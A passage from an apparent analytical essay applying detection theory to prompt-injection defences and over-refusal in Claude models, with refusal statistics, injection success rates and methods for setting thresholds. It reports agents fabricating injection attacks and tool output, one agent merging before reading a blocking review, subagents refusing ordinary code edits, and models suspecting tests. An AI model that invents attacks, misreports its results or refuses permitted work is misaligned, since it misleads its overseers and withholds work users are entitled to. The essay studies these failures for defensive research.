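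A commentary on the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that Anthropic enlarged the cybersecurity margin again, but false alarms were less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch. A larger margin alone would increase false alarms, so the filters probably also got better at telling attacks from harmless requests. Anthropic still warns users of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks.

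### Harmless requests in system cards

Anthropic also tests each new model on curated requests and publishes the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The harmless requests concern sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. They cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, as do the harmful requests used for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives these results, from which we can estimate sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c):

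| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| Opus 5, Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.65% | 0.59% | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% | 5.6 | +0.9 |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 98.51% | 0.49% | 4.8 | +0.2 |

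(The estimates count every safe reply to a harmful request as a hit, even if the model redirected the user instead of refusing.)

On Claude.ai, where each model's system prompt includes safety instructions, all three models handled more harmful requests safely than on the API but also refused more harmless ones. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the criterion was almost 0.5 lower and sensitivity changed little, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments with system prompts. Fable 5's sensitivity on the API is too uncertain to compare because it depends on a refusal rate of 0.01%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

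Fable 5 users could often be switched to another model even though its over-refusal rate is 0.01%. That rate seems to contradict the exam test, since both measured the model with its filters on. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the switch to another model was also on during Anthropic's tests. If a filter sent a harmless request to Opus 4.8 and Opus answered it, the request would presumably not count as refused. The test requests may also have included little ordinary biology.

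The Opus 5 results are for the model without its production filters, so they exclude the false alarms those filters add. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's cybersecurity filters block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's and catch nearly as many harmful requests. One reason is a policy change that allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. For Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs that an account is trustworthy. In detection theory, this means assuming different attack rates for different users.

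### Low false alarm rates after training on attacks

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests and strongly resist attacks. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some filters lifted, refused 0.03% of the harmless requests and achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests on the API, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, and also resisted injections better. Developers train such models on many manufactured attacks, so this training doesn't have to cause frequent false alarms.

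The results are weaker evidence against the idea that models absorb the attack rate of their training data, because that rate affects false alarms less when a model is better at telling attacks from harmless requests. A model with a d' of 4.9, like Opus 5 on the API, would refuse only about 0.7% of harmless requests even if it had fully absorbed the rate from training data that was half attacks and weighed both errors equally, and it would look well-behaved on most tests.

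Opus 5 did better than 0.7%, however. If misses and false alarms were equally serious, its criterion on the API would be best when harmless requests outnumbered attacks by about 26 to 1. If its training treated misses as worse, the implied attack rate would be even lower. So either attacks were scarce among comparable training examples, or later training corrected what the model had learned. The 26-to-1 estimate is rough because it relies on the far tails of the two bell curves.

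Part of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 also came from a higher criterion. Opus 5 handled slightly fewer harmful requests safely on the API (96.3%, against 97.5% for Opus 4.8). Converting both models' rates gives a rise in sensitivity (d') from about 4.7 to 4.9 and in the criterion (c) from about 0.4 to 0.7.

Resisting injections is also a separate skill from deciding when to refuse users, so a model could answer users' requests freely and still treat every instruction in a document as an attack. Few developers publish how often their models mistake harmless tool output for an injection. In the summaries of the Opus 5 and Fable 5 cards, Anthropic reports how well the models resist injections but gives no false alarm rate. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an injection benchmark, but that result measures only how the model handles real attacks.

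Agents read so many tool outputs that even a low false alarm rate would matter. If an agent read 50 harmless outputs per task and had an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for an attack, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of its tasks.

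## Case reports of agents announcing attacks that never happened

To prove that an agent invented an attack, its owner has to show that the attack text was never in anything the agent read. Two users of Anthropic's Claude have published their attempts to do this in enough detail for readers to follow each step.

### The email agent

The email agent ran in Claude Code with nobody watching. Each new email started a fresh run, in which the model read the message, sorted it and sent the owner a summary on his phone. When the alert about an injection came, the only email that had arrived around then was a confirmation that he had registered for an online conference. From the log, madewithlove reconstructs what happened:

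1. The model looked in the wrong folder for the script that fetches email, and its command failed.
2. In about 90 seconds, it issued more than 25 commands that did nothing for the task, such as printing "hello" to see whether the command line still worked.
3. It found the script and fetched the email. The result was about 52 KB long, so Claude Code saved it to a file and gave the model a 2 KB preview, with a note that the rest was on disk.
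4. The preview listed the size of the email's body as zero. This is normal for an email with several parts, whose text comes further down, but the preview stopped before that point. The model never opened the file.
5. Gmail delivers the text of an email in base64, a code that represents data as ordinary letters and digits, so the next step was to decode it. The model ran the right command, but on base64 text that it had made up. The decoded result looked like a real email and contained an injection.

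The attack clearly came from the model, because its own command contains the encoded text. The decoder returned that text as tool output, in the same form as a genuine email, so only the command just before it showed where it came from.

This detail weakens the objection that a model trained only on its own output gets no practice at writing injections, because the commands a model writes are part of its output. If Anthropic trained the model on inboxes with base64-encoded attacks that it had to copy into decoding commands, the model practised writing injections in encoded form. Whether its training included such tasks is not public.

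### The coding session

Jeff Huber, who publishes as therealjhuber, was building an app with two agents. Claude Code wrote the changes, OpenAI's Codex reviewed them, and software merged the ones that passed. He had used Claude Opus 4.7 for about ten days and switched to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic released it on 28 May 2026. Two nights later, the new model made an ordinary mistake, then fabricated three things in about half an hour.

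| Time on 30 May | What the model wrote | What it later found or admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 02:32 | It had merged a change before reading the review that blocked it | The mistake was real, and a later change fixed it |
| 02:37 | An injection had turned up while it was reading a documentation file | A search for injection-like text found nothing, and it withdrew the note before publishing |
| 02:51 | An injection had appeared in a file of Codex's review output, and Huber should decide what to do | After Huber asked whether this was real, it searched both review files and found nothing |
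| Before 03:01 | A command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers | The command had returned an empty list |

The supposed injection was an attempt to create a shortcut in Git, the program that tracks changes to code, for saving changes without the usual checks. The model had just skipped a check by merging too early, which may be a coincidence. The second report placed the attack in a different file, but it wasn't independent of the first, which was still recent in the session and gave the model an attack to repeat. The two reports therefore count as one invented attack, and the model's other invention in the session was not an attack.

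The evidence is weaker here than in the email case. The model wrote much of the account itself, including quotations it extracted from its own transcript. In its first note, the model wrote that the injection had appeared when a tool read the file and was not in the file itself. Refuting that would require searching everything the tools returned to the model, not just the files. The model's confession doesn't settle the matter either, since the model could have invented its explanation. Still, the model's changing account of where the injection was and its made-up numbers favour Huber's conclusion that there was no attack.

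Other alarming reports turn out to be true. The Daily Claude reports that the website The Cutting Room Floor served Claude Code an instruction to wipe its working folder, which the agent refused to do. The evidence came from outside the model. Users posted screenshots of what the agent had seen, and a second user reported seeing the same text on the site about a week earlier.

### What set off the inventions

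Both agents had trouble with tool output. The email agent got a zero where it expected a message, and the coding agent replaced an empty list with numbers. Huber also mentions unreliable tool output that night, but does not report a missing result just before the first invented injection. Other evidence suggests that this is a general weakness. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8 and found that the model, like its predecessors, sometimes retried a failed action many times and sometimes fabricated missing inputs instead of pointing out the problem, both of which the email agent did.

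Models don't always invent what is missing, however. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports two tests of what it calls missing-context hallucinations, each with 500 prompts. The prompts in one test call for running code, reading a file or querying a database when the model has no tool for doing so. Those in the other refer to something that isn't there, such as a missing attachment. A model passes if its reply identifies what is missing. Opus 4.8 did better than every other model in the comparison on missing tools. It did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 on missing references, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

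These tests are easier than the situations the two agents faced. Each test is a single prompt, with nothing at all where the missing content should be. The email agent was halfway through a familiar procedure with working tools, and its preview contained accurate data that looked like an empty email. A model could pass both of Anthropic's tests and still fail in that situation. The tests also don't record whether the invented content is an attack.

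Session length may explain part of the coding case. Huber's session was very long, and Claude Code had compacted it repeatedly, replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which these summaries recorded the partial output of timed-out commands as confirmed results, which the model accepted in later sessions. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when he continued one user's session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failures. But a long session can't be necessary for inventing an attack, because the email agent started afresh with each message.

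### Why the invention was an attack

Models also invent things that have nothing to do with attacks. *Edward James Young's Shortform* describes Claude Code running unattended to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message in the user's name and then obeyed it. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, reports the same confusion. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one of its own models inventing instructions for itself around the time of a compaction, in a training run that OpenAI did not use for the final model. In all three reports, the model invented a message from someone entitled to give it instructions. A tendency to fill gaps explains why an agent invents something, but not why it invents an attack in particular.

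The owner of the email agent would have expected it to invent a newsletter or receipt, but his setup may have hidden such cases from him. The agent archived newsletters without notifying him, so he would have had little reason to check whether one existed. If it had invented 999 newsletters and one injection, he might have investigated only the injection.

Selection of this kind probably can't fully explain these reports. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 web pages per million. If a model filled gaps with attacks at that rate, it would invent about 125,000 harmless texts for every attack. Claude has enough users that this many harmless inventions might go unnoticed, but it seems more likely that something in the context or the training raised the chance of inventing an attack.

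Both owners suspected that warnings in the context caused the false reports. The coding agent received its manual of warnings again at every turn. Huber's third example supports this explanation, because the invented numbers were supposed to be garbled output from a faulty connection, the other worry that night. But he describes no invented attack during the ten days with Opus 4.7, so if the manual was much the same then, warnings alone were not enough to cause one.

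These cases don't show whether warnings or training caused the false alarms, because people write warnings for the same situations in which developers train models on attacks. An agent that reads strangers' email, for example, has probably been both warned about attacks and trained on them.

The penalties used in training explain the coding case better than the email case. The coding agent only announced that it had seen an injection and never produced a document containing one. An agent might learn to do this if training didn't penalize false reports. The email agent first had to write an email, encode it and decode it, which is a strange way to get a reward for reporting injections. Shortcut cues explain even less, since neither agent was given any suspicious wording. At most, the situation itself could have been the cue.

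### A less suspicious model that still invented an attack

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic confirms in the system card that it removed this training for Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty. Other results in the card also suggest that Opus 4.8 is less suspicious. The table gives the success rates of injections against both models, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

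| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, at least one success in 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, single attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Computer use, single attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Browser use, share of attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Browser use is the exception, but Anthropic's testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an injection, without giving a rate. More misses and fewer false alarms are what a higher criterion would produce. For example, suppose that Opus 4.7 mistook 1% of harmless tool outputs for injections. A rise in the criterion large enough to explain the coding results, with no change in sensitivity, would cut that to about 0.2%. (This treats every resisted injection as a detected one, although a model can ignore an injection without noticing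 it.)

The evidence on refusals is mixed. Opus 4.8 over-refused clearly less than Opus 4.7 in an automated audit, where another model probed Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated sessions. But on single harmless requests, the two refused at about the same rate on the API (0.36% and 0.31%), and Opus 4.8 refused slightly more on Claude.ai.

In the simplest version of absorbed prevalence, training on attacks sets one general level of suspicion, and all three kinds of false alarm rise and fall with it. If so, Opus 4.8 should have invented fewer attacks than its predecessor, but it still reported the same nonexistent attack twice two days after its release.

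A single case can't show that the rate went up, since Opus 4.7 may have invented attacks more often without anyone reporting it. The training that Anthropic removed may also have had little to do with injections. Anthropic links the removal to Opus 4.8's performance in a simulated retail business, where it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals, but not to the injection results. The model presumably still trained on many injections.

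The case fits more easily with the prediction that a higher criterion does little against invented attacks. Opus 4.8 could be slower to suspect real text but just as likely as before, or more likely, to make text up. yurukusa (2026), who collects other users' bug reports, says that people who saw Opus 4.8 fabricate results fixed the problem by going back to Opus 4.7. The usual trigger was a batch of commands that Claude Code had partly cancelled. These reports are second-hand, and Anthropic's own tests of missing context show no clear decline.

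Another possibility is that Opus 4.8 learned to disclose problems too readily. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that when Anthropic asked the model to summarise coding sessions that contained flaws, it pointed them out 96.3% of the time. That figure covers only sessions with real flaws, and training that raises it could also raise the rate of false disclosures. The invented note in Huber's session was written as a disclosure and included an assurance that nothing had run. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the model, describes signs of paranoia in some places and says they are probably related to the push for honesty and for avoiding mistakes. That is one writer's impression, but the idea can be tested, because a model that discloses too readily should invent bugs and failed tests as well as attacks.

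### Text that the developer inserted

Sometimes a model reacts to real text that the developer added to its input and the user can't see. Claude Code used to add a reminder to the files it read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* attributes a wave of refusals in April 2026 to this reminder. Subagents, helper copies of the model, read a few files and then stopped, reporting that they had received an instruction not to improve the code. The instruction was real, but they applied it far too broadly. Anthropic has since removed the reminder from Claude Code because it no longer had a measurable security benefit.

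Reminders in Anthropic's chat app are more likely to turn a model against its user. In long conversations, Anthropic adds a reminder to the end of the user's message, and Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* points out that the model receives it as if the user had written it. A model that has learned to distrust planted instructions could then accuse the user of planting the reminder. The user, who never typed it, would naturally conclude that the model was imagining things, although the model would have misread real text as an attack. According to UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, users complain that their long chats end up as discussions of the reminders.

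A model's own account is little help in telling whether the text it reports was really there. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize sent Claude "How are you?" written backwards to see whether odd-looking text would trigger a reminder. Claude mentioned in its reasoning that an ethics reminder seemed to have triggered, then told usize that there was no such thing. Claude may have denied a real reminder or made one up, and only a record of the full input could show which.

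Inserted text probably does not explain either of the two main cases. The email agent's log contains the command in which the model wrote the attack. The coding session is less certain, because yurukusa's *Cluster Tracker* dates the first report of Anthropic's servers inserting text into Claude Code to 24 May 2026, six days before the session. Anthropic would have no reason to plant a Git shortcut that skips checks, but other inserted text could have made the model suspicious.

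Some models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 raised this possibility unprompted in 26.3% of runs of one sabotage test, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7. The suspicion is correct there, but it would be a false alarm in ordinary use. Developers score almost every episode of reinforcement training, so a model that learned only how often it is tested would suspect a test everywhere. Anthropic reports that during ordinary internal use, Opus 4.8 seldom reasons about what an evaluator might want, and that it rates real sessions as more realistic than most simulated ones. The model seems to rely on evidence from the session, although training may also give it little reason to voice the suspicion.

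### An experiment to separate the causes

The two cases establish that agents invent attacks, and the email log shows how one invention unfolded. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Nor can they identify the cause, because missing output, warnings and training on attacks all occurred together. An experimenter could vary them separately. For inventions that begin with a gap, the rate is a product:

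P(invented attack) = P(gap) × P(invention, given a gap) × P(attack, given an invention)

Unreliable tools raise the first factor, and a model's habit of filling in missing information raises the second. Warnings and how common attacks were in its training data should mainly affect the third, which no published test measures.

Researchers could train three copies of an open-weight model on the same email tasks, harmless messages and injections. The copies would differ only in how much of the training loss the injections account for, say 50%, 5% and 0.1%. Each copy would then process thousands of harmless emails. In a random half of the runs, the tool would return the full message. In the rest, the researchers would delete the body, cut it short or replace it with an error. They would record the complete input so that they didn't have to rely on the model's account of what it had read.

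The instructions would also vary, with some runs containing no warnings, some warning about injections, and some warning at equal length about another rare event, such as forged invoices. If the absorbed prevalence explanation is right, the share of inventions that are attacks should rise from the 0.1% copy to the 50% copy even without warnings. If mentioning a danger is enough to make a model invent it, injection warnings should lead all three copies to report injections that aren't there, and invoice warnings should do the same for forged invoices. If injection warnings have a much larger effect in the 50% copy, the model has probably learned to treat a warning as a sign that an attack is coming.

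Three additions would test the remaining explanations. Some runs could begin after hours of unrelated work, to test the effect of long sessions. Some copies could learn from the text of the emails as well as from their own replies, to test the objection that models get no practice at writing injections. Others could lose reward for every false report. If that stopped the bare announcements but not the fabricated emails, the coding case and the email case would have different causes.

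The experiment needs many runs, because only those in which the model invents something to fill a gap are informative. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack share of 20% from one of 5%, it would need about 75 inventions per condition. If the model filled one gap in ten, that would take about 750 runs with damaged output per condition, or 6,750 for the nine combinations of training mixture and warning. If it filled one gap in a hundred, it would take ten times as many. Anyone with access to Claude could run the part that varies the gaps and the warnings, but only Anthropic could vary the training mixture of the model that produced these two cases.

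## Setting the threshold for the attack rate of real use

A developer can lower a detector's false alarm rate without waiting for experiments to show what raised it, because the threshold can be set separately from training. The detector needs to train on many varied attacks, far more than appear in real traffic, to learn how attacks differ from harmless text. The developer can then set the threshold based on how common attacks are in real use and how bad false alarms and missed attacks are.

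A training set full of attacks can therefore be suitable for teaching a model to tell attacks from harmless requests and still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Decision trees, for example, tend to rank cases best when trained on balanced data but make the fewest errors when trained on data in its natural proportions. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) considers a half-and-half training set reasonable when the real rate is not yet known, because the developer can correct the probabilities later.

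### Correcting for a known attack rate

Suppose that attacks make up a share t of the training data and a share π of real traffic. If attacks and harmless inputs each look the same in both, the correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every input:

log-odds in use = log-odds from the model + ln[π/(1 − π)] − ln[t/(1 − t)]

Elkan proves the equivalent formula for probabilities. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied events such as wars, where cases without the event can outnumber cases with it by thousands to one. In logistic regression, the correction changes only the intercept (the constant term), not the weight of each piece of evidence.

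If a detector was trained on data that was half attacks but is used where one input in 1,000 is an attack, the correction subtracts the excess of 6.9 calculated earlier from the log-odds. A reported probability of 99% then becomes 9%.

The costs then determine how high the corrected probability must be. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to flag an input when the probability of an attack is at least

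cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for the probability of an attack is 1/101, or about 1%. This corresponds to raising the cutoff on the detector's original scale from 50% to about 91%. For the detector with d' = 3, that is the threshold of 2.27 worked out earlier.

The harm from a mistake can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while refusing an honest customer costs it $20. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. An agent could likewise refuse to send money on an email's instructions on little evidence of an attack, but require much more evidence before refusing to summarise the email.

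Neural network researchers call a version of this correction *logit adjustment*, after the logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. Aditya Menon and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for data in which some classes have very few examples. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the basic step as subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from its logit. The adjusted network then treats all classes as equally common, which is wrong for attacks because they and ordinary requests are not equally common in real use. If half the training examples were attacks, the subtraction would not change the network's predictions at all. A developer also has to add the logarithm of each class's share in real use to its logit.

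*Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that the class shares a network has in effect learned can differ from those in its training data, so it estimates them from the network's own predictions. The difference matters for language models because they are trained in several stages with different data mixtures, so there may be no single t to subtract.

### Estimating the attack rate

Real traffic arrives without labels, so the developer also has to estimate π. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this with a loop:

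1. Start with the attack rate in the training data.
2. Correct every input's probability for the current rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation–maximisation, or EM. It needs accurate probabilities from the detector. If the detector is overconfident that even a small share of harmless inputs are attacks, the loop counts them as attacks.

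Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, need only the detector's decisions. They imagine a pneumonia detector that trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and a doctor wants to know the real rate. Their method uses the hit rate H and false alarm rate F from labelled data. With two classes, it reduces to solving the earlier equation for the trigger rate for π instead of F:

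π = (flagged share − F) / (H − F)

The detector can be inaccurate, as long as H and F differ and each rate has the same value in real use as in the labelled data.

When attacks are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 6.77% of traffic, with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.68%. The estimated attack rate is 0.09/86.6, or about 0.1%. If the developer mistakenly puts the false alarm rate at 6.5%, the estimate triples to 0.3%, and if they put it at 6.8%, the estimate is negative.

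The developer would need about 330,000 labelled harmless inputs to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough that the standard error of π is half of π's true value. Labelling a random sample of real traffic gives the same precision with about 4,000 inputs, of which about four would be attacks. It also doesn't depend on test data resembling real use.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes how to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using the detector's scores to decide which inputs to sample more heavily. In the example, the developer could halve the standard error by labeling 2,000 random flagged inputs and 2,000 random unflagged ones, then weighting each group's attack rate by its share of traffic.

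Wu and Resnick also estimated what share of comments on news topics were toxic in 2022. The rate was 7.8% on Reddit, 9.4% on Twitter and 12.9% on YouTube, so a threshold set for one site would be wrong for another. Attack rates probably differ far more between an agent's channels. A developer therefore needs separate labelled samples of user messages, strangers' emails, web pages and tool outputs, and new samples as traffic changes.

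#### A test of corrections without labels

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) tested the EM loop on language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Outsiders don't know what class shares these models have learned, so the researchers substituted each model's average prediction on a development set. They then resampled five test sets to vary how common each class was.

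The loop helped a little where Jev, a commercial model, was badly calibrated. It lowered the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. It made no reliable difference on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples first helped much more. In a broader set of simulations on the hate speech data, the loop alone reduced Jev's error from 27.1 to 25.4 points, while recalibrating before running the loop reduced it to 7.1.

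Jev and two similar models put the share of hate speech at 44% to 58% on average, although the true share was 31%. Either an inflated expectation of harm or a broader definition of hate speech could explain the gap. The experiment also did not include anything as rare as one case in 1,000, where errors in the probabilities would matter more.

### What can replace a threshold in a chat model

A filter's developer can correct its score or move the cutoff, but a chat model produces a reply rather than a score. It may refuse in many different wordings or only after a helpful first paragraph, and it may refuse requests about chemistry more readily than requests for fiction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A developer could make those phrases less likely, but the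 model could still refuse in other words.

The mixture of training examples can help set the threshold. By Elkan's reasoning, harmless examples should outweigh attacks by the factor β from detection theory, which combines how common attacks are with how bad each kind of error is. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 10, so attacks should carry about 9% of the weight in training. Giving them only 0.1%, to match the real rate, would make the model miss too many attacks.

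This calculation applies separately to each context the model distinguishes. Developers rarely know what those contexts are, so they try several mixtures and compare the results, as in the Manacá scan. Elkan also argues that changing the mixture has little effect on some standard learning methods. It may also have little effect on a large network that fits its training data perfectly.

#### Instructions about how certain to be

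Stating the attack rate in the system prompt takes less work, but the effect is hard to predict. Most of the assistants in Laubrock's experiment overreacted to a stated rate.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different instruction, which told models to call a text unsafe only if they were at least a given percentage certain. The hit rate was measured with the threshold set so that 1% of safe texts were flagged. When the instruction asked for 90% certainty, the hit rate of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chat messages. Because the false alarm rate was 1% in both cases, the instruction must have changed how the model ranked the messages. The improved ranking is useful, but a developer who only wants to move the threshold can't rely on this instruction.

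#### Strict limits on false alarms

Chegini and colleagues mainly asked whether a filter works better when it reasons before giving a verdict. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without reasoning.

| | Accuracy at the default threshold | Hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% |
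| Without reasoning | 76.9% | 40.0% |

Reasoning made the filter more accurate overall, but much worse at the strict setting that rare attacks require. It pushed scores towards 0 or 1, so mistakes looked as certain as correct verdicts. When someone asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools, the model's estimate of the probability that the request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned about scams and vulnerable viewers. No threshold can remove errors like this from the filter's results without also removing most of the attacks it correctly flags.

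Asking a model to state its confidence usually worked less well than reading the probability from its output. At the strict setting with reasoning off, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using output probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score better, but developers can run the same comparison on any filter.

#### A second check

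A second check that runs only on the inputs flagged by the first has a higher share of attacks among its inputs. If the detector with d' = 3 uses the threshold for traffic that is half attacks, about 1.4% of the inputs it flags are attacks, 14 times the share in all traffic. The developer should set the second check's threshold for the 1.4% rate.

If the second check is as good as the first, uses the same threshold and makes independent errors, the two together catch 87% of attacks and flag 0.45% of harmless inputs. A single detector would have to flag 3.1% of harmless inputs to catch as many attacks. But a second check that makes the same mistakes as the first would not correct them.

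Combining different kinds of judgement can help. Chegini and colleagues showed this on another task, detecting answers that aren't supported by their sources. At a false alarm rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 51.8% of these answers without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 58.0%.

#### Responses between refusing and complying

An agent can also ask its user before it acts. Suppose that a question does a tenth as much harm as a wrong block, a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, and the user always answers correctly. The agent should then ask when the probability of an attack is between 0.1% and 90%, and block only above 90%. With d' = 3 and one attack per 1,000 inputs, asking reduces the total harm per million inputs from the equivalent of about 35,000 wrong blocks to about 13,400.

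However, the agent would ask about nearly 7% of harmless inputs, and only about one question in 78 would concern a real attack. People would probably start approving requests without reading them, which the calculation assumes they never do. Instead of asking, the agent could continue with the task and ignore any instructions in the suspicious text. This has little effect on the task unless it depends on those instructions.

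### Training that reduces false alarms

Three recent training methods reduce false alarms without an estimate of the real attack rate. *Refuse without Refusal*, published in September 2026, presents the reason-only training described earlier, which leaves out the refusal sentence. Contrastive refinement, from Lu and colleagues, adds a stage before safety training that teaches the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently internally. The table compares each method with ordinary safety training.

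| Model and training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless lookalikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, refusal and reason | 98% | 61% | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, reason only | 94% | 29% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 93% | 41% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3, contrastive refinement first | 91% | 15% | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 95% | 66% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5, contrastive refinement first | 94% | 29% | 2.1 | −0.5 |

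(The Llama 3.1 figures use MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. The others use five collections of harmful requests and OR-Bench, so only rows for the same model are comparable.)

Both methods raised sensitivity and the criterion. For the reason-only method, how much of the effect came from each depends on the test. On AdvBench, the models trained with and without the refusal sentence refused the same number of harmful requests, so the gain in sensitivity looks larger there.

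An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* shows that a model can learn to associate refusing with a single word. The researchers used the same 256 harmful requests each time, but added the refusal sentence only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on replies that gave only reasons. Its answers to questions about drugs and killing hardly changed. The share of harmful requests was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

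In another version, every reply to a harmful request began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason. The model answered 44% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 71% without the greeting. A fixed opening can therefore increase false refusals even when it contains no refusal.

Lu and colleagues attribute false refusals to similarity between prompts. Training on one prompt also changes the model's replies to others, roughly in proportion to how similar the network's internal responses to them are, so a refusal learned from a harmful request spreads to harmless requests that resemble it. With ordinary safety training, refusal became more likely even for general prompts. The probability of refusing a question about hurricanes reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Adding contrastive refinement before safety training largely prevented this. Both versions then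 trained on the same 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 general examples, so the share of harmful requests alone can't explain the rise.

Contrastive refinement used XSTest's harmless questions, so results on other tests are more informative. Adding those questions to ordinary safety training instead left Llama 3's refusals on OR-Bench unchanged at 41%. Contrastive refinement also lowered Llama 3's scores on two sets of science questions, from 56% to 51% on one and from 45% to 39% on the other.

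#### Training agents to act as if the attack were absent

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that stop when a tool's output tells them what to do next. In its example, a user tells an agent to change a password without help. An undefended model fetches the verification code and changes the password, while a defended model stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers blame training that constantly discourages following planted instructions in tool outputs but rarely teaches the model to follow legitimate ones. If nearly every instruction in tool outputs during training was an attack, a model that learned the attack rate for that context would behave this way.

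Their method, published in October 2026, uses a frozen copy of the model to generate tasks, many of which require the agent to follow legitimate guidance from a tool. The frozen copy then solves the tasks and writes injections for them. A second copy is trained on the tasks both with and without the injections. In both cases, it learns to match the next-word probabilities that the frozen copy produced without an injection. The correct reply is therefore the same in both cases, and the model gets no practice at announcing attacks.

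The researchers compared this with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, on Google's Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters:

| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |

In the AgentDyn benchmark, outside content may include legitimate instructions that the agent must follow, so a model that distrusts every instruction in outside content does badly. The filter Prompt Guard 2 did worse when attacks were present. It reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 16.1%, but the agent completed only 42.9% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64.0% without the filter and 80.5% with RAISED.

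These results suggest that an agent can resist injections without becoming reluctant to act. But the researchers used only fixed attacks not adapted to the defence, and they counted completed tasks rather than false reports of attacks.

### If attackers respond to the threshold

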